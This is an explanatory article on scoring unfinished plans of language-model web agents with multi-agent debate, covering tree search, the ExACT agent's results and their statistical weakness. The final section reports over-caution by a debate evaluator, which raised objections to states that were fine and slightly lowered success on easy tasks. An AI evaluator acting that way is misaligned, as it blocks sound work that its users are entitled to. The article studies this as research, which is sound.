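# Multi-agent debate for scoring the partial plans of language-model agents

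## How a language model scores an unfinished plan

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link or running a command, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. These agents often make mistakes early in tasks that take more than a few steps. A common remedy is tree search, in which the agent tries several actions, scores where each one leads, and decides which branches to extend. Scoring is difficult because the task isn't finished, so the score can only be an estimate of how likely the task is to succeed. Another call to a language model usually provides this estimate, which is often poor. In multi-agent debate, one attempt to improve these estimates, several model instances give arguments about the unfinished task, and other instances read those arguments before the system produces a score.

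### State, trajectory, policy and value

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical task for a web agent: "Find me the cheapest red Toyota car below $2000." The agent starts on the home page of a classified-ads site, types "Toyota" into the search box, gets a page of results and then has to decide what to do next.

The state is the situation the agent has reached, including the site's whole database, which the agent can't see. The agent therefore works from its trajectory, the sequence of pages seen and actions taken so far. *ExACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which describes a web agent that uses debate inside its search, writes the trajectory as τ = {o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ}, with o for observations and a for actions. A policy takes the goal and the trajectory and returns the next action. A value function takes the same inputs and returns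 a number from 0 to 1, an estimate of the chance that the agent will succeed from here. The environment reports the actual outcome only at the end, as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The evaluator is whatever produces the score along the way, whether one model or several.

Suppose the results page puts the newest ads first, and the top ad is a red Toyota for $1,900. An evaluator might score this state close to 1, even though the cheapest car on the page may not be the cheapest on the site. Yu and colleagues found this confusion among their own agent's errors. A high score for a bad state is a missed fault. Now suppose the agent re-sorts the results by price, and the page fills up with $40 hubcaps. Sorting by price is the right step, but the page looks worse than before, so an evaluator may raise a false alarm by marking it down.

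### Asking one model for a score

Most later systems build on the approach in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers into 24 using arithmetic. A state is the equations written so far and the numbers left over. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, writing 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. A "value prompt" asks GPT-4 whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, and the permitted answers are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible". The prompt encourages GPT-4 to try a few quick sums and use common sense about size (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). Yao and colleagues sampled this judgement three times for each candidate and kept the five best candidates at each step. The search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, while GPT-4 reasoning straight through without search solved 4%.

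Scoring plans separately doesn't suit every task. For a writing task, Yao and colleagues instead showed the model five candidate plans together and had it vote for the most promising one.

Koh and colleagues adapted the idea to websites. They give a model the task, recent screenshots, the actions taken and the current URL, and ask whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, whether it is on the way to succeeding. Success scores 1, "on the way" 0.5 and failure 0. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the final value is the average of 20 sampled answers.

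*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) still describes partial solutions as judged by a prompted model or by a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025), the model writes its rationale before its score, and the score depends on the rationale. Anything that changes the reasons the model sees, including debate, can therefore change the score.

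Why take 20 samples? Write each sampled score as

score = true value + b + e

where e is random and differs from sample to sample, and b is an error that the model makes every time it sees this state. Averaging n independent samples divides the standard deviation of the random part by √n, so 20 samples shrink it by a factor of about 4.5. They do nothing to b. If a model always overlooks the sort order on the results page, the twentieth sample overlooks it too.

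Koh and colleagues measured how much the averaging helps on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of simulated shopping, classifieds and forum sites. Their GPT-4o agent succeeded on 24.5% of tasks without search. With search, it succeeded on 28.5% using one sample per score, 32.5% using five and 37.0% using 20. Replacing the model's score with the benchmark's true reward raised success to 43.5%. The remaining gap of 6.5 points is only 13 tasks, so its exact size is unreliable. It probably understates the room for improvement, though, because the true reward only recognises finished tasks, while a perfect value function would also give credit for partial progress.

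Yao and colleagues give an example of a fixed error, one that more samples would be unlikely to correct. Their crossword solver abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 rated a remaining clue impossible to fill. GPT-4 treated "agend", an obsolete but valid word, as a misspelling of "agenda", so the solver sometimes gave up on boards it had already solved. When the researchers turned off this pruning, the solver found the correct solution in 4 of 20 games, including three that the pruning version had failed to solve within its 100 steps. But the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, so the evaluator was useful despite its false alarms.

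### Monte Carlo tree search

A search that always extends the highest-scoring branch relies completely on its evaluator. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) relies on it less, because it divides its effort between high-scoring branches and little-visited ones and keeps average scores that later evidence can correct. The method comes from computer Go. Wei, Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2025 survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, that the language-model version has no opponent and looks for a good sequence of actions for a single agent. The search repeats four phases until the budget runs out.

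In selection, the search starts at the current state and walks down the tree it has built so far. At each state s it takes the action a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(a|s) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average score found so far beneath that action. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken it, and the sum runs over all the actions b available at s. P(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives the action, and c sets how much weight exploration gets; Yu and colleagues use c = 1. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy likes and the search has neglected. It shrinks as an action's own count rises and grows as the counts of its rivals rise. (The survey gives an older rule whose bonus is c · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), with no role for the policy's preferences.)

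Expansion comes when the walk reaches a state with no branches yet: the policy proposes some actions from it. In the third phase, simulation, the Go programs played the game out to the end. Language-model agents usually ask the value function for a score v instead, and this is where a debate can go. Backpropagation then carries v back up the path. For every action on the way, the search adds 1 to N(s,a) and moves the average:

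Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + (v − Q(s,a)) / N(s,a)

The visit count has to increase before the other update, which divides by it. Yu and colleagues print the two updates in the opposite order, which would cause a division by zero on the first visit if followed literally. When the budget runs out, their agent takes the action with the most visits.

In the Toyota example, the agent is on the results page, with the newest ads first. The policy proposes opening the top ad (P = 0.5), sorting by price (P = 0.4) or searching again with different words (P = 0.1). We set c = 1 and start every Q at 0. The scores in the last column are invented to show what a good evaluator might give.

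| Iteration | Open top ad | Sort by price | Search again | Action taken | Score v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Open top ad | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 | 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | Sort by price | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 | 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88 | 0 + 0.14 = 0.14 | Sort by price, then one step further | 0.80 |

At the first iteration no action has any visits, so every bonus is zero, and the tie goes to the action the policy rates most likely, opening the ad. The evaluator returns 0.10 because this ad is not known to be the cheapest. At the second iteration the total count is 1. Opening the ad now has a bonus of 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25, while sorting, still untried, has a bonus of 0.4 × 1 / 1 = 0.40 and is selected. At the third, sorting is well ahead, so the search goes through it to a state one step deeper, which scores 0.80. The average for sorting rises from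 0.60 to 0.60 + (0.80 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.70. If the budget ended here, sorting would be chosen because it has two visits and opening the ad has one.

If the evaluator instead misses the fault and scores the top ad and everything beyond it at 0.7, the second iteration compares 0.7 + 0.25 for the ad with 0.40 for sorting and opens the ad again. The third, fourth and fifth iterations do the same. The search first tries sorting at the sixth iteration, when the bonus for sorting has grown to 0.4 × √5 ≈ 0.89, slightly more than the ad's total of 0.7 + 0.19. Koh and colleagues limited their search, a simpler best-first method, to 20 states per decision. With a budget of that size, one missed fault uses a quarter of the effort. With a budget of five, the search ends before trying sorting, which was the better move.

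A false alarm can waste less of the search. Suppose the evaluator scores the ad correctly but gives the sorted page, full of hubcaps, 0.05. The search goes back to the ad for one iteration, gets another 0.10 there, and returns to sorting on the fourth iteration. The mistake wasted only one visit because the alternative was poor too. If a mediocre alternative had been scoring 0.5, the search would have taken longer to return. A search that deletes a branch after one bad score, as the crossword solver does, would never return to it.

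### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tried to quantify this. Their agents all used CodeLlama-13B to write SQL database queries and small Python programs for school-level maths problems. The experiments varied the evaluator and compared three ways for the agent to use it. The simplest method, re-ranking, writes several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revises a complete program over several rounds. The third method, a form of MCTS, builds the program one line or clause at a time.

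To control accuracy, Chen and colleagues first simulated the evaluator. They computed a score s from the known right answer and then, with a set probability, changed it to 1 − s. Tree search did worse than both simpler methods when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less. Its results rose sharply at 90% accuracy, where it began to beat them. The often-repeated threshold of about 90% comes from this result, but the evidence for it is limited. The paper's tables mark gains over re-ranking as statistically significant only when the simulated evaluator is never wrong. With that evaluator, tree search solved 76.2% of the problems in one SQL collection, against 71.0% for re-ranking, but it had no statistically significant advantage on a harder SQL collection or on the maths problems.

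Real models did worse. Chen and colleagues showed each evaluator a correct and an incorrect program and counted how often the correct one scored higher. GPT-4-Turbo reached about 76% on the SQL collections and 94% on maths, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got between 64% and 72%. When they showed GPT-3.5-Turbo whether a query ran and what it returned, its accuracy on the easier SQL collection rose to 90.0%, right at the supposed threshold, but tree search still did slightly worse than re-ranking (66.0% against 67.0%). This doesn't quite contradict the threshold, because ranking one pair of programs correctly nine times in ten is a different skill from soundly scoring a long series of candidates that the search keeps selecting for their high scores. When a wrong partial program scored well, the search kept extending it and explored few alternatives. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

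The tree search in these experiments had CodeLlama finish each half-written program several ways, then scored the completed versions instead of the partial program, because the models had trouble judging partial programs in a preliminary study.

The 90% figure comes from models from 2023 and early 2024 and need not hold in other settings. On Koh and colleagues' 200 web tasks, tree search with GPT-4o's imperfect scores reached a 37.0% success rate, while generating whole trajectories and picking the best with the same evaluator levelled off at around 30%. The web agent carries out each action and looks at the resulting page before scoring it, which is probably easier than judging code that hasn't been run. Still, as in Chen and colleagues' results, a bad evaluator has more chances to mislead a search that uses it at every step than a method that uses it once at the end.

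### Scores far from the end of the task

Accuracy also varies within a task. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) examined value functions trained by reinforcement learning. (Researchers in that field call such a function a critic, but in work on debate a critic is a model that looks for faults.) They took agents partway through household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and purchases in the simulated shop WebShop, sampled several possible next actions from the same point, and played each one out several times to measure how well it did. Then they checked whether the trained function ranked pairs of actions in the same order. It did so fairly well near the end of a task, but its ranking got worse with more steps to go and approached chance when the most steps remained.

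Part of that decline may come from how it was measured. Early actions often make little difference to the eventual outcome, and a few play-outs measure small differences poorly. These are also trained functions that predict total reward, and a large prompted model might decline more slowly. Still, a planner most needs help in the early states, where a wrong turn does the most harm. Liu and colleagues addressed the problem by training the function to predict eventual success as well as reward. Their full method averaged 51.75% on one tool-use benchmark, compared with 43.25% without the success prediction.

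Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that an agent that always takes the action with the best immediate score can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose action A scores higher than action B. There is a possible world in which everything after A is worth nothing and B leads, one step later, to a reward as large as you like. Keeping several candidates at once doesn't solve this, because for any fixed number of candidates there is a world with enough high-scoring decoys to push the right first step off the list. But an agent that looks one step ahead succeeds in some worlds where every purely step-by-step method earns nothing.

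These are worst cases, and they assume scores that need not contain any information about the future, whereas a good value function does contain it. The proofs therefore count against evaluators that rate how sensible the last step looks instead of the plan's prospects, but not against scoring states in general. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of misjudgment happens in practice. They had a small Llama model answer questions by moving through a graph of facts that always contained a path to the answer. Step-by-step scoring often chose a trap at the first move and rarely recovered. The different methods performed about equally when the researchers forced the correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap.

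### Two forms of debate

Taking more samples does not correct the errors they share, and looking further ahead requires more model calls and, on a live website, real clicks. Debate instead gives the evaluator reasons it would not have produced by itself. Researchers have used the word "debate" for two quite different procedures.

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues had several instances of a language model answer the same question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. No instance is assigned a side, and the procedure needs no judge. When four instances score whether the Toyota search is on track, the hope is that their answers will mention different things. Three might mention only a red Toyota under $2,000, while the fourth mentions that the newest ads come first. The other three can then lower their scores, whereas an average of the four original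 scores would have given the fourth answer little weight. This works only if at least one instance detects the problem. If all four are copies of a model that never checks the sort order, none of their answers will mention it, and the exchange may simply make them more confident. It is also not obvious that reading one another's answers improves on a panel, in which several evaluators score separately and a formula combines the results. Experimenters have since tested this directly.

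*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the older, opposing form of debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check unaided. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Because each debater looks for the other's weakest point, the debate follows one line of argument to a claim small enough for the judge to check, and the judge doesn't have to survey every fact about both places.

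All of this rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They called it an empirical matter, and their test of it was small. Two programs debated which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a weak classifier. With six pixels revealed, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not forge them, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence it reveals can't be a lie.

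An unfinished plan fits this pattern rather well because the trajectory is a fixed record that both sides can cite. One debater argues that the agent is on track because it has found a red Toyota within budget. The other argues that it isn't, because the page is sorted by "newest first" and nothing yet shows that this car is the cheapest. The judge might never have considered the sort order on its own, but now it only has to check it. Yu and colleagues use this arrangement for their web agent, with one model call for each side and another for the verdict.

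In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted to train the debaters over many games, so that bad arguments would lose and honest ones would become the winning strategy. A planning agent, however, normally uses an off-the-shelf model that is told which side to argue and hasn't been penalized in training for bad arguments. Debaters in the original game also resign when they have no hope of changing the judge's mind, but a model told to explain why a plan is failing will usually give an explanation even if the plan is fine.

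## Web navigation: opposing arguments and a judge inside tree search

Yu and colleagues used opposing debate in a web agent called R-MCTS (Reflective Monte Carlo Tree Search). The agent is part of ExACT, which they released in October 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. R-MCTS completed 307 of 910 web tasks (33.74%) when a debate scored its states and 296 (32.53%) when a single model did. Luck could easily produce a gap of 11 tasks, and the two evaluators differed in more than the debate, so this is weak evidence that debate helps.

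### How three model calls produce a score

R-MCTS scores a state with three calls to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. Each call includes the task, the actions so far and screenshots. One prompt asks for "the most convincing evidence why the agent is NOT on the right track", in at most 100 words. Another, nearly identical, asks for the opposite case. In the third call, the model acts as judge: it reads the trajectory and both arguments, writes out its thoughts and picks one of five status codes, A to E, which the program turns into a number between 0 and 1.

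Yu and colleagues give a variant of the Toyota task as an example. The agent must find the cheapest red Toyota priced between $3,000 and $6,000 and return a link to it. Its only action so far has been to type "red Toyota" into the search box, and it now has a page of results.

The argument against the agent is that the results include cars outside the price range or of the wrong colour. The argument in its favour is that it has reached the results page for "red Toyota", where a 2007 Yaris at $3,000 and a 2007 Corolla at $6,500 look relevant. The Corolla is over budget, so this argument contains a mistake.

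The judge's prompt includes a warning that either opinion may be wrong. The judge concludes that the agent has reached the results page but hasn't yet identified the cheapest car, and picks code C, for an agent that "still needs a few more actions". Code A means the agent has stopped with the correct answer, and B means it is very close to finishing. The printed prompt omits the wording of D and E, which presumably cover less promising states.

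C seems a fair verdict, but the debate is limited. Each debater makes one statement without seeing the other's, so nobody points out the price of the Corolla, and the judge has to catch any mistakes alone. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, by contrast, Bob could answer Alice's objection about the passport. Yu and colleagues define their evaluator in general terms as several models that each estimate a value, plus a step that combines the estimates. In the version they built, however, the debaters don't give scores, and only the judge's verdict becomes a number.

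### What one letter does to the search

The paper doesn't give the codes' numerical values. For illustration, A could be worth 1, B 0.75, C 0.5, D 0.25 and E 0.

Suppose also that the agent is back on the home page with two serious options, typing "red Toyota" (P = 0.6) and opening the site's list of car ads (P = 0.3). The selection rule is the same as in the previous section, again with c = 1. The search tries typing first because it has the higher probability, and the judge gives the resulting page a C. If every later state on that branch also gets a C, the search first opens the car ads on the seventh iteration. If the argument against the agent had carried more weight and the judge had given D throughout, the search would have switched on the fourth iteration. With B throughout, it would have switched on the eleventh.

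One letter can therefore decide whether a small search looks at the alternative at all.

### The benchmark and the search limits

VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on working copies of three kinds of website, with 234 on a classified-ads site, 466 on a shopping site and 210 on a Reddit-style forum (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *WALT*). Every task depends on visual information, and about a quarter come with a picture, such as a photo of a phone that the agent has to advertise for sale. A program checks the agent's answer, the address of its final page or the contents of that page, and gives no partial credit. Humans succeed on 89% of the tasks.

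The agent sees a screenshot with a numbered box around each element it can use, along with a text list of those elements. It replies with commands such as "click", "type", "scroll" or "go back", and ends the task with "stop" and an answer.

Yu and colleagues also ran the GitLab tasks from WebArena, an older and less visual benchmark. Their released scripts cover 196 of these tasks, which is consistent with the success rates they report for their MCTS agents.

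They used the same version of GPT-4o to choose actions, argue both sides and judge. At each state the policy generates up to 20 suggestions, and the search keeps the five most common. Trees are at most five actions deep. The agent searches for up to five minutes, takes the most-visited action for real, then searches again from the new page. It can take at most five real actions per task. Koh and colleagues had used the same limits on depth, branching and real actions, but their search stopped after 20 states instead of after a set time.

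Yu and colleagues changed some of the benchmark's instructions, which matters when comparing their results with anyone else's. GPT-4o often found the right item and described it correctly, but failed because the checking program required the agent to finish on that item's page. Yu and colleagues thought the instructions were ambiguous, so they added a sentence to 127 of them telling the agent to go to the item's page and return the link. On a sample of classified-ads tasks, the new wording raised the success rate of Koh and colleagues' search agent from about 27% to 39%.

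Every agent in the ExACT experiments got the new wording, so it doesn't favour debate over the single evaluator, but it does inflate ExACT's lead over scores from elsewhere. In December 2024 the public leaderboard, as Yu and colleagues reproduced it on Microsoft's research blog, had ExACT first with 33.70% and Koh and colleagues' agent second with 26.40%. When Yu and colleagues reran the older agent with the new wording and their own improved browser, its results on the three sites work out to about 29.2% overall, which removes more than a third of the apparent lead.

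### Where the gains came from

The table gives success rates, with token use in brackets as a multiple of ReAct's. ReAct is a plain agent that writes some reasoning and then acts, without tree search.

| Agent | Evaluator | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 28.6% (1×) | 13.8% (1×) | 23.2% (1×) | 11.3% (1×) |
| MCTS | Single | 37.6% (7.2×) | 23.8% (9.5×) | 29.4% (8.9×) | 19.9% (5.7×) |
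| R-MCTS | Single | 40.2% (7.3×) | 25.2% (7.3×) | 31.9% (7.6×) | 20.9% (6.0×) |
| R-MCTS | Debate | 41.0% (7.4×) | 28.7% (9.7×) | 32.3% (10.1×) | 23.5% (8.8×) |

The difference between MCTS and R-MCTS with a single evaluator comes from what Yu and colleagues call contrastive reflection, a way of learning from earlier tasks without retraining the model. After each task, the agent finds the actions whose immediate score differed most from the average score the search later gave them. It prompts GPT-4o to predict the result of each action, then shows it the actual result and has it write a short lesson. In the Toyota task, for example, the prediction was a page of red Toyotas, but the actual page showed a mixture of other things. The agent stores the lesson and adds it to the prompt for similar later tasks. It keeps separate lessons for choosing actions and for scoring states.

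Only the gain from the third row to the fourth comes from debate. The reported rates imply that plain MCTS solved 275 of the 910 VisualWebArena tasks, reflection added 21, and debate added another 11. About seven of those 11 were on Reddit, and about two were on each of the other sites. Debate also added five on GitLab, from 41 of 196 tasks to 46.

Yu and colleagues report an average gain from debate of 1.6 points, which gives each of the three sites equal weight. The Reddit site had the largest gain and the fewest tasks, so weighting every task equally lowers the average to 1.2 points. Their best-known claim, a relative improvement of 6% to 30% over the previous best agent, combines the effects of debate, MCTS and reflection. The previous best agent, from Koh and colleagues, solved roughly 266 tasks in the rerun. R-MCTS with debate solved 41 more, of which switching to MCTS accounts for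 nine, reflection for 21 and debate for 11.

Inspection of individual searches suggests that debate contributed even less. Yu and colleagues examined 80 randomly chosen tasks by hand and found that R-MCTS with debate did better than Koh and colleagues' agent on ten of them. They attributed six of those wins to reflection and three to the way MCTS balances exploration with exploitation, which leaves one for debate and everything else. Ten tasks is a tiny sample, and a better score can be hard to spot when reading through a search, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact split.

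### What the extra tokens bought

Averaged over the 910 tasks, debate raised token use from about 7.5 to 9.3 times ReAct's. Each of the 11 extra successes therefore took as many tokens as running ReAct on about 150 tasks. Moving from ReAct to R-MCTS with a single evaluator took far fewer tokens per extra success, equivalent to about 64 ReAct runs.

The debate's three calls use more tokens than 20 sampled scores, probably because the 20 samples answer one prompt, which a model provider typically counts once. The debate sends the task, trajectory and screenshots three times. But plain MCTS also used more tokens than R-MCTS with a single evaluator on both Reddit and Shopping, even though reflection adds text to the prompts, so some of the variation in token use must come from how each search unfolded rather than from the evaluator.

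Yu and colleagues also varied the number of states per tree on the classified-ads tasks while keeping the debate. With 15 states, the agent succeeded on 47.5% of tasks and used roughly 12 times as many tokens as ReAct, compared with 41.0% and 7.4 times in the main experiment. Replacing the single evaluator with debate had added 0.8 points on the same site, so a larger tree is probably the better first use of extra tokens. They didn't test the larger trees with the single evaluator, so it's unclear whether debate becomes more or less useful as the tree grows.

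The other half of ExACT tries to avoid running a search for every task. Yu and colleagues turned 35 searches, including their dead ends, into transcripts and trained GPT-4o on them. Without any search, the trained model succeeded on 27.8% of the classified-ads tasks in a text-only version. R-MCTS with debate achieved 32.1% there, so the trained model reached 87% of that success rate with well under half the tokens. The 27.8% overstates how well the trained model handles new tasks, because it includes tasks from the training data. The model succeeded on 80% of those and on 18.6% of the rest. Debate scores helped to choose the training examples and appeared in the transcripts, but Yu and colleagues did not train a matching model on searches scored by a single evaluator.

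### Eleven tasks and sampling error

An agent whose true success rate is about 33% will not score exactly 33% on every set of 910 tasks. Its score will vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.33 × 0.67 / 910) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

and the difference between two independent scores of this kind has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The 1.2-point gain from debate is about half of that. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +5.5 points, so the data are compatible with debate doing some harm or quite a lot of good.

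This calculation is a little unfair to debate because both agents attempted the same 910 tasks. Most tasks were probably too hard for both or easy enough for both, so they don't help us compare the agents. The comparison depends on how many tasks only one agent solved, which Yu and colleagues don't report. For a net gain of 11 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the agents' results could have differed on no more than 25 tasks, with 18 solved only by the debate agent and seven only by the other. That would be remarkably few, since the policy samples its actions at random and two runs of the same agent might well differ on more.

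If the agents disagreed on 10% of tasks instead, an experiment would need more than 5,000 tasks to detect a 1.2-point gain reliably. Repeating each run several times would also help. The paper gives one success rate per configuration and no error bars.

Reflection makes repeated runs more important because the agent carries lessons from one task to the next. An early lesson, whether useful or misleading, can affect many later results, so the 910 outcomes aren't fully independent and the true uncertainty may be larger than these formulas give.

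Debate did better on all four sites, which is mildly encouraging. If it had no effect and each site were a coin toss, that would happen one time in 16. Reflection's 21-task gain is also within the range of chance by the simple calculation. The gain from search as a whole is outside that range, since plain MCTS solved about 70 more tasks than ReAct.

### Differences besides the debate

Even a statistically solid gain would be hard to interpret, because the two evaluators differ in several ways at once.

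The single evaluator averages 20 sampled answers to a multiple-choice question, while the debate ends in what appears to be one verdict. Averaging improved Koh and colleagues' agent by 8.5 points. The debate did at least as well without that noise reduction, which counts in its favour. A single verdict may be much better when the judge has read two arguments first.

But the debate could be better for reasons that have little to do with argument. The judge reads up to 200 words of notes about the page before it decides, and any notes might help, even two neutral descriptions of the screenshot. A cleaner experiment would compare the debate with a judge that reads two such descriptions, and would give both the same number of verdicts to average. It would also be useful to test the debate with 20 judges voting. Yu and colleagues ran none of these versions.

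The methods also take different amounts of time, which matters because each search is limited to five minutes. The judge can't start until both arguments are ready, whereas a provider can generate 20 samples in parallel. If debate is slower, its trees contain fewer states and the experiment understates its value, but if it is faster, the experiment overstates it. The main results don't include the number of states in each tree.

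The evaluator also affects what the agent learns, because reflection finds mistakes by comparing the evaluator's scores with the averages in the tree. Some of the 11 tasks may therefore come from better lessons rather than better scores during the search. That would still be a benefit of debate, but an agent without reflection would not get it.

Running MCTS with debate and without reflection would settle that last question. Yu and colleagues seem to have run a similar test in an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The full agent succeeded on 33.7% of tasks. Without lessons for scoring states, it succeeded on 32.9%, or about eight fewer tasks, so those lessons contributed nearly as much as the debate. Without lessons for choosing actions, it succeeded on 30.2%.

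Plain MCTS with the single evaluator also succeeded on 30.2% of tasks. Its token use, averaged across the three sites and weighted by number of tasks, was 8.6 times ReAct's, the same as the ablated agent's. The match on both figures suggests that the two results may come from the same run. If so, the ablation removed the debate along with reflection, and there is no result for debate alone. If the debate was still running in the ablated agent, it did not improve the success rate without reflection.

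### Success rates are an indirect test of scores

If debate gives more reliable scores, good states should score high and bad ones low. Yu and colleagues report only whether the agent finished its tasks, which is only loosely related to how reliable the scores are. A better score affects the result only if it changes which action the search visits most. It can't help if the policy never proposes the right action, or if the agent picks the right item but gives its answer in the wrong format, which was one of the errors they found.

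An evaluator that removed most scoring errors could add more than the 1.2 points gained with debate. Koh and colleagues gained 6.5 points by using the benchmark's true reward, but their search method was different, so the number doesn't carry over directly.

A direct test would be fairly simple. A researcher could take a few hundred states from saved searches, run the agent several times from each one, and record how often it succeeded. Both evaluators would then score the same states. Comparing their scores with the recorded success rates would show how many missed faults the debate corrected and how many false alarms it added, which can cancel out in an overall success rate. Liu and colleagues did something similar for trained value functions in text games. The ExACT results contain only a hint of such a trade-off, in how the gains and losses vary with task difficulty.

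One reason debate might miss many errors is that GPT-4o plays both debaters and the judge, so the debate doesn't correct a mistake it makes in all three roles. Yu and colleagues examined the debate version's searches and found that most errors came from GPT-4o misreading the screenshots, for instance by mistaking which product was in a given row and column. The agent also still made the sort-order mistake described in the previous section, which is the kind of fault an opposing argument ought to expose.

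### The benchmarks since 2024

Web agents have improved a great deal since ExACT, mostly by other means. In October 2025, Prabhu and colleagues reached 52.9% on VisualWebArena with an agent built on GPT-5, which they compared with R-MCTS and other methods. Their system explores each website in advance and turns features such as searching, filtering and sorting into tools that the agent can call in one step. To find the cheapest blue kayak, the agent calls the search tool with "price" as the sorting option. The results arrive sorted by price, so the agent no longer needs an evaluator to notice sorting mistakes. The newer model and a limit of 30 steps instead of five also helped, so the score isn't directly comparable with ExACT's 33.74%. It is still far below the human score of 89%, though models newer than GPT-5 can probably do better.

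Methods that need less computation have also caught up with the early tree searches. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that reuses experience from past tasks. The agent did better on VisualWebArena than Koh and colleagues' tree search and used far fewer tokens. This fits the ExACT results, in which lessons from earlier tasks added more successes than debate did.

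On WebArena the change is easier to interpret because the underlying model stayed the same. The tree-search agent in *WebOperator* (2025) uses GPT-4o and succeeds on 54.6% of all tasks and 52.8% of the GitLab tasks, compared with 23.5% on GitLab for R-MCTS with debate. The two papers may not have used identical sets of GitLab tasks, and the agents see and act on pages differently. Even so, the 29-point gap is much larger than the 2.6 points that debate added on GitLab. *WebOperator* attributes its gains to a search that handles each kind of action differently and backtracks safely.

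*Plan-MCTS* (2026) searches over plans instead of individual clicks and uses an ordinary action-level MCTS agent as a baseline. *Agent Alpha* (2026), which covers computer use more generally, has one evaluator score several action sequences side by side. The evaluator's instructions are to trust only what is visible in the screenshots, look for small differences between similar sequences and avoid giving them identical scores. Side-by-side scoring is a partial alternative to debate because it also gives the evaluator something to compare a state with, but no agent argues that the state is bad.

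Nobody appears to have used a newer model to repeat the comparison between R-MCTS with a single evaluator and R-MCTS with debate. Debate could help less now. Newer models read screenshots more accurately and often reason at length before answering, so a single evaluator may already raise the objections that GPT-4o needed a separate debater to find. But debate could also help more, because a stronger judge might be better at dismissing a bad argument, such as one that recommends a $6,500 car to a buyer with $6,000.

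## Why debate helped on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones

Debate gave Yu and colleagues' web agent 11 more successes than a single evaluator did, nearly all on hard tasks. On easy tasks, the agent did slightly worse with debate. Yu and colleagues attribute this to over-caution, which they call "over-thinking", where debate produces objections to states that are fine. A later system that uses debate on mathematical models shows a similar pattern. In both cases, the gains on hard problems are modest and the losses on easy ones amount to a handful of tasks.

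### The results by difficulty

VisualWebArena labels a task easy if a person would need three or fewer actions to complete it, medium if four to nine, and hard if ten or more. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of tasks at each level, and the counts below are calculated from those shares. The intervals are calculated as if the two runs were independent.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Single evaluator | Debate | Difference | 95% interval |
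|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 298 | 50.7% | 49.3% | −1.4 points | −9 to +7 |
| Medium | 317 | 33.6% | 34.1% | +0.5 points | −7 to +8 |
| Hard | 295 | 19.9% | 23.6% | +3.7 points | −3 to +10 |

All three intervals include zero. The claim that debate helps on hard tasks and hurts on easy ones also requires the two effects to differ. They differ by 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 5.3. If debate had the same effect at every difficulty level, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three.

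The task counts are also inconsistent with the overall success rates. Weighting the rates for each difficulty level by these counts gives 34.8% and 35.7% overall, but Yu and colleagues report 32.5% and 33.7%. Counts of 205 easy, 378 medium and 327 hard tasks reproduce all six rates in the table and both totals. They also fit the results for ReAct and plain MCTS, so Yu and colleagues probably used them. Perhaps they sorted the tasks by the benchmark's label for overall difficulty, which also reflects how hard the images are to interpret. In that case, some of the "hard" tasks may be hard because of their images rather than their length.

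On these reconstructed counts, debate reduced successes on easy tasks from 104 to 101, but raised them from 127 to 129 on medium tasks and from 65 to 77 on hard ones. The loss on easy tasks can't be statistically significant, whatever happened on individual tasks. Even if the two agents' results differed on only three easy tasks, all three would favor the same agent by chance one time in four. The gain on hard tasks could be significant, but only if the agents' results differed on no more than 30 of them. At that limit, the debate agent alone would have succeeded on 21 and the other agent alone on nine.

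Differences of this size appear elsewhere in the same results. Replacing the older best-first search with MCTS, without debate, lowered success on hard tasks from 18.4% to 16.5%. That is a drop of six tasks, twice the loss that debate caused on easy tasks, and Yu and colleagues do not explain it.

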